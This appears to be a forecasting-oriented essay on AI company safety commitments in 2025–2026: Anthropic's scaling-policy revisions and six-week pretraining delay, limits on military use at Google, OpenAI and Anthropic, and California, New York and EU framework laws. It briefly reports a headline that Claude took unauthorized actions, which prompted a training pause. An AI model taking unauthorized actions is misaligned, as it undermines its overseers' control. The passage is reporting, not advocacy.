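The first two rules still contain a duty to pause, but they depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic acknowledges it often won't have. They also leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

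Two other changes in version 3.0 received less attention. The first removed the policy's lower threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The second change removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks. Anthropic mentioned neither change in its announcement, and GovAI found no explanation in the policy for removing these weapons from the list.

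Losing the lower threshold mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6. Still, the threshold disappeared just as models were approaching it, so it could not serve as a warning.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

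Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Thresholds were much harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

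The company also thought it could not meet the higher standards alone. It cited RAND's conclusion that the top level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it argued that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the biggest change in the new policy was the move away from an implied promise to pause, though Anthropic's announcement does not use the word "pause".

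Another argument for the new policy is that Anthropic might report risks more candidly with less at stake. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it a reason to keep finding that its models fell just short.

GovAI's two reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first and came to support it, on balance. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. They also had several objections:

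- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A report that admits a high risk will never attract as much attention as a pause.
- Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.
- Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.
- If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

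The third objection is hard to answer, because competition may explain why a company won't stop for a year on its own, but not why it can't promise a minimum budget or a delay of a few weeks.

### A bad promise or a broken one?

Whether the old promise was a mistake is separate from whether Anthropic broke its word by dropping it. Karnofsky thinks the promise was a mistake and that changing it was legitimate. Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees that it was a mistake. He wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, but thought it would be odd to do so only because the company had "accidentally promised some dumb things". He still sees version 3.0 as the end of Anthropic's experiment in governing itself. GovAI's reviewers accept most of Anthropic's reasoning but fault the company for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

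Anthropic appears to have complied with the policy as written, since it is not known to have released a model without the safeguards required by the version then in force. It also changed the rule before any model had reached the higher levels, when keeping the promise had not yet required it to pause.

Karnofsky defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by writing that the policy had "always" warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to GovAI, the first version contained only the narrow exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the broader clause a year later without pointing it out. In 2026 it revised the policy under its general power to amend it, which would have let it drop any promise for any reason. It did not rely on the broader clause, since it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet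 arisen.

Anthropic therefore broke no rule, but it withdrew a promise that people had reasonably relied on. The two criticisms, that the promise was a mistake and that dropping it was a breach of trust, lead to different predictions. If the old promise was too demanding, the less demanding ones in version 3.0 should last longer. If Anthropic is willing to revise any promise that becomes inconvenient, forecasters should discount the new ones too.

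### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

The next threshold in the policy to matter was the one for automating AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason.

Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds, and doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would have to bring two such years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

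Anthropic gradually made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 removed the threshold about entry-level researchers. Version 3.1 clarified that the remaining threshold meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' output. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic explained the last two changes, but a suspicious reader could have predicted that the threshold would keep changing.

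On November 10, 2026, Anthropic instead told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

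METR had already suggested that the decision was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

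The public can't repeat this calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions publicly, which is an improvement, because outsiders usually don't know what has been withheld.

The November decision somewhat supports the argument about honesty. Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold once doing so could no longer force it to stop work, and it based the declaration on a forecast, before any single model qualified. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and companies have strong legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

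The decision also shows what the February revision spared Anthropic. The nearest equivalent rule in version 2.2 required safeguards beyond ASL-3. If Anthropic had kept that rule, it would have had to show in November that it had those safeguards, change the rule then, or stop. Under version 3.4, it has to do security research, keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on the results with outside review, but none of these tasks requires it to pause.

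### The six-week delay

Anthropic announced a delay anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow AI development and said the company had already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

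Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

That remark also helps show that the policy did not require the delay. The appendix on competitors requires Anthropic to wait only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful, and Amodei claimed neither. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

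The delay covered only part of Anthropic's work. The company could continue to train and improve its existing models, and Amodei still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Other measures came with it:

- Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.
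- Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment.

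The November delay was Anthropic's second slowdown of the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the first, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. That pause followed incidents, as OpenAI's did after the attack on Hugging Face. If Amodei's account is right, the November delay is stronger evidence of restraint, because no accident forced Anthropic to act.

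Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, and by the close they were up 15.9%, at $106.45. The rise is not a reliable measure of how investors judged the six-week delay, because Anthropic had been public for only eleven days and rumors had spread over the weekend that it had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Still, the rise weakens the claim that the delay was a costly sacrifice, at least for shareholders.

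Others doubted that the delay was real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. Both have a point. Only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and it announced the delay after the original start date had arrived. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with employee-like access, and they may be able to settle the question if they choose to report on it.

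Anthropic also had something to gain from a delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds better versions of itself. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A delay gave Anthropic a good answer to such critics, so it is less surprising, though it may still have been sincere.

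### Restraint after a withdrawn promise

A forecaster who concluded in February that Anthropic would no longer pause might have given a 10% chance that the company would delay a major training run by at least a month for safety reasons before the end of 2026. If an arbiter accepts Amodei's account, that forecast did badly, with a Brier score of 0.81.

The company's later statements would not have helped forecasters much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took its October filing with the stock market regulator to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. Within about a month, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down on its own.

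The delay still doesn't show that Anthropic kept its original promise. It is long enough to count on Habryka's Manifold market and is partly about security, but the market was about the October 2023 commitments, which no longer existed and so can't have caused the delay. So whether Anthropic would delay and whether its promise would bind it had different answers in the same year.

How much the delay should change a forecast depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Suppose a forecaster thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be a company that will accept heavy losses for safety or one that will accept only small ones. The first kind might have a 60% chance of announcing a six-week delay in a given year, and the second kind a 40% chance. Seeing the delay should then raise the probability that Anthropic is the first kind from 50% to only 60%. A delay of a year, or one that let a rival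 take the lead, would be much stronger evidence, because the second kind of company would almost never choose it.

OpenAI's conduct supports the same conclusion. It had a written rule about Critical models and released Astra just under four weeks after its first warning, while Anthropic had no rule that applied and chose to wait at least six weeks. Two cases can't show that written rules make no difference, but they suggest that both companies will accept delays of weeks whether or not a rule requires them. Neither case shows what they would do if safety required a delay of months.

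Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much less Anthropic will do alone than he wants the law to require. He would have it block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which closely resembles what Anthropic promised on its own in 2023. He also suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more powerful model to develop the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic will try by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that it is not always obvious when circumstances have forced its decision.

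January 2027 will be a better test. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its progress is inadequate, but it has not published a standard for adequate progress, so it can start pretraining whenever it judges its progress adequate. A forecaster could ask whether, before pretraining starts, Anthropic will publish the security and alignment improvements it required and evidence that it made them.

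## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two limits on US military use of its models, and the government punished it heavily. Google and OpenAI had promised broader limits but gave them up under much less visible pressure. The Pentagon picked all three companies, along with xAI, for AI contracts in July 2025, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

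### Google's weapons principle

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Some resigned. On June 1 Google said it would not renew the contract, and six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

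The principles listed uses that Google would not pursue. One was weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

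Google removed the whole list on February 4, 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Those promises arguably still rule out the worst kinds of surveillance, since the old limit on surveillance also relied on international norms, but they don't rule out weapons.

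Manyika and Hassabis announced the new principles without mentioning that Google had removed the list of forbidden uses. This was therefore a quiet revision, though reporters noticed it the same day.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's rules for customers used to ban "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. On January 10, 2024, the company published a rewritten policy that omitted the military ban. Customers still could not use its models to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make the rules clearer. The Intercept reported the missing ban on January 12.

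OpenAI then explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. This is a reasonable objection to the old wording, which would have stopped a military hospital from using ChatGPT to summarize its paperwork. But OpenAI could have written an exception for such work, and this was also a quiet revision, because OpenAI gave its reasons only after the press had found the change.

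In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. OpenAI said this was consistent with its remaining rules because the systems would defend against pilotless aircraft. In 2025 it won one of the four Pentagon contracts, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain the contract documents, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" to logistics.

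OpenAI announced a further deal, to put its models on classified networks, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI says the contract bars the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two limits closely resemble those Anthropic was defending. But OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and its published wording on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

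### What Anthropic gave up and what it refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the uncontested facts of Anthropic's dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use it to analyze foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons and malicious hacking. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

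In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Even these limits may have been somewhat flexible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception.

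Anthropic's limits existed only in contracts. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's later arrangement may be stronger in this respect, because OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained.

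### The ultimatum and its cost

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. As Lin observed, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential.

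Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to the military. He formally designated Anthropic a risk on March 3, under two laws.

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them.

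Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But the estimate in Lin's order was a forecast, and she blocked the measures challenged in her court within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, and Lin replied that the company had done well because of her injunction. Her explanation is plausible, but it leaves the true loss unclear. Anthropic's expected loss is more relevant to why it refused, and it had good reason to expect a heavy one.

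### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Michael's emails weakened the government's case. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he wrote to the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

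Lin set aside the designation under that law and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, though no appeal against the August ruling seems to have become public. An earlier appeal, against her March injunction, had been on hold at both sides' request until a court in Washington ruled on the other designation.

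That court, the D.C. Circuit, hears all challenges under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

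Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny the military its use, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic argued that it had no hidden means of switching Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

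The Pentagon's supporters think the limits were unreasonable whatever the law says. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to any particular operation and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

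Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that it was punishing the company for refusing to accept a contract term. This is the courts' most useful disagreement for forecasting. A company that refuses quietly might lose little more than the contract if Lin is right, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, any supplier that insists on such a limit runs the same risk as Anthropic.

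On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, so the second designation stands for now.

Anthropic has kept both limits, and the Pentagon, the customer they applied to, has been replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the move was nearly complete.

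### Why one limit held

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit ruled out | Weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms | All military use | Mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Where it was written | The company's own principles | The company's own usage policy | Terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted |
| Known pressure at the time | General competition for defence work | General competition for defence work | An ultimatum with a deadline |
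| Result | Quietly revised, February 2025 | Quietly revised, January 2024 | Kept so far |

The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic's limits were narrow. A ban on all military use rules out a great deal of harmless work, so a company that keeps one gives up more revenue as the defence market grows. Anthropic's limits let it sell the Pentagon almost everything else, and it could defend each limit with a specific argument about what Claude could do safely.

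But once the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses, keeping even a narrow limit would lose the whole contract. The narrowness of Anthropic's limits therefore helps explain why it still had them in February 2026 better than it explains why it kept them after the ultimatum. The limits may also be narrow because Anthropic had already given up the restrictions it cared about least, leaving a few that it cared about a lot.

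Employee opinion clearly mattered at Google in 2018, when a staff revolt produced the principle, but it did not stop Google from dropping it in 2025. Google had already shown that it would resist such pressure in 2024, when it fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with Israel. It is also not obvious that staff at the three companies wanted different things, since the court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity.

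Companies may differ in how much they stand to lose by disappointing their staff. Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and people who joined for that purpose might have left. There is no public evidence of how many would have.

How much a company depended on the contract explains very little about whether it kept its limits on military use. A $200 million contract would have been less than 0.1% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024. Google still dropped its principle before winning the contract, probably because it was thinking of the whole future market for military AI. Anthropic was much smaller, and the government threatened it with far more than losing the contract.

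The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic may have been more important. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, while the case was in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. A company whose product the government wants can reasonably hope that a punishment won't last. But Anthropic could not have known this in February, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that counting on it was risky.

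Public attention fits the cases better, as long as it means attention at the moment of decision. Google edited its principle even though it was famous. Google and OpenAI each chose when to edit their web pages, with no deadline and no customer publicly demanding the change. Anthropic had to answer a specific demand by a set hour while the press followed the talks. Amodei had also published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on both uses. If he had given in, the public would have known what he had conceded and to whom.

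Public attention also made the consequences of refusing worse, if Lin is right that the government was retaliating for public criticism. It may also have made it harder for either side to back down. If so, a company might do well to publicize its limits early if it wants them to last, but not if it mainly wants to avoid a fight.

Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. Only one limit survived, so anything true of Anthropic alone will seem to explain it, including the character of its chief executive. The companies also faced different tests. Anthropic defended a narrower limit against an ultimatum, and nobody knows whether Google or OpenAI would have done the same. Anthropic's general reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the company withdrew its best-known safety promise on the day Hegseth made his threat.

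The number of companies that kept their limits on military use depends on how the question defines keeping them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction for small samples, estimates the probability that the next such promise will be kept as the number kept plus one, divided by the total plus two. If Anthropic counts as having kept its limits, one company in three did, and the rule gives (1 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. If a company must have kept all the limits it had at the start, Anthropic fails too, and the rule gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2.

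Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic will also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the same designation. OpenAI is the most likely to have its limits tested this way, and outsiders may not learn the result for some time. The government released the 2025 contracts only after a lawsuit, and it blacked out much of what it released.

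## Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require AI companies to write a safety framework and follow it, but let the companies decide much of its content. California already required large AI companies to keep some of their promises when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a different one.

### Three sets of rules

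California passed Senate Bill 53 after a stronger bill, SB 1047, failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then asked a group of experts how to regulate the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December, and the state later amended it to follow California's text closely.

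The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to meet those duties. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in another way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
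| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risks |
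| Must they follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How they may change it | At any time, with a published justification within 30 days if the change is material | Much the same | At any time, with a record of how and why; regulators get the new text within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
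| In effect | January 1, 2026 | Due January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

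The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

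### The rule on revisions

SB 53 directly addresses quiet revision. A large developer that makes "a material modification to its frontier AI framework" must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

This is needed because, without a change log or explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted.

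But the 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it can weaken a rule first and explain later. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. The law also doesn't require the company to mark what it changed or admit that the new rule is weaker. The company could publish a complete new text with an upbeat explanation, and only readers who compared the two versions would notice that the rule had been weakened.

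OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 took effect, without mentioning that it had dropped its rule on retesting and weakened its promise of outside checks. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publicly justify both changes if they were material, as they seem clearly to have been.

SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the law's rule on revisions didn't apply because Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with SB 53. The main change in version 3.0 would have met the rule anyway, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law makes this harder, but a company can still drop a commitment if it does so openly.

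The EU Code is stricter about telling regulators. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework and every update, while the public may get only a summary. Officials could therefore see that a company had weakened its framework when nobody else could. This may also be how Mistral could sign the Code without publishing a framework.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI could have used their existing frameworks to comply with these laws. Both wrote new ones.

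Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

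The two documents set different requirements for models that could help people build weapons. Under the voluntary policy, a model reached the first weapons threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Anthropic explained when it first activated the matching safeguards. Reaching that threshold triggered the ASL-3 protections, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

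The Frontier Compliance Framework also sorts models into tiers of risk, but Gallagher reports that the tiers have no binding safeguards attached. If so, Anthropic could release a dangerous model with weaker protections than ASL-3 and violate only its voluntary policy.

OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. The framework's top tier for cyber abilities closely matches the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework.

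The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not. In the latter, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". It also says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, but doesn't say what it will do when the risk is not. The promise to stop development, which could cost OpenAI the most, therefore appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

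### Is the binding document the thinner one?

Gallagher thinks Anthropic responded to the law by committing to as little as it could, and she expects other companies to do the same. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

Anthropic explains that its voluntary policy describes what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. OpenAI similarly said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. It also wants to be free to use its own definition of catastrophic harm and to cover models below the legal thresholds for computing power.

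This explanation has some merit, since a company would probably write fewer ambitious rules if each one could lead to a fine. But it also supports the critics' main point, because the more ambitious rules are the ones a company can drop without breaking the law.

In OpenAI's case, the charge is only partly right. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks that signatories to the EU Code agree to assess, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for it after release. OpenAI also promises to publish a change log with a justification for each material update, which might have prevented the omissions of April 2025. The law seems to have led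 OpenAI to consider more dangers but promise less about how it will respond to them.

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about "its management of catastrophic risk", wherever the statement appears. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary framework could break this rule, unless it made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

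Commentators also disagree about whether legislators should demand more. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She suggests leaving them to an independent body of experts under government supervision, like the one that sets American accounting standards.

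### Accusations under SB 53

As of early December 2026, California doesn't seem to have brought a case against any company for violating SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so watchdogs can do little more than publish their complaints.

The Midas Project has made at least two complaints. Its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, so a similar complaint based on the Preparedness Framework would be harder to bring today.

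The group's second complaint, based on the new document, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The company's framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI had not assigned any when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had instead tested the models against the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

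The missing tiers alone may not be a violation, because OpenAI wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and didn't clearly promise to publish one for every model. The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to excuse. OpenAI states in the framework that it estimates this risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments when a model comes out. OpenAI could argue that the alignment tests it published for Astra amount to a summary, but a court might want something closer to what the framework describes.

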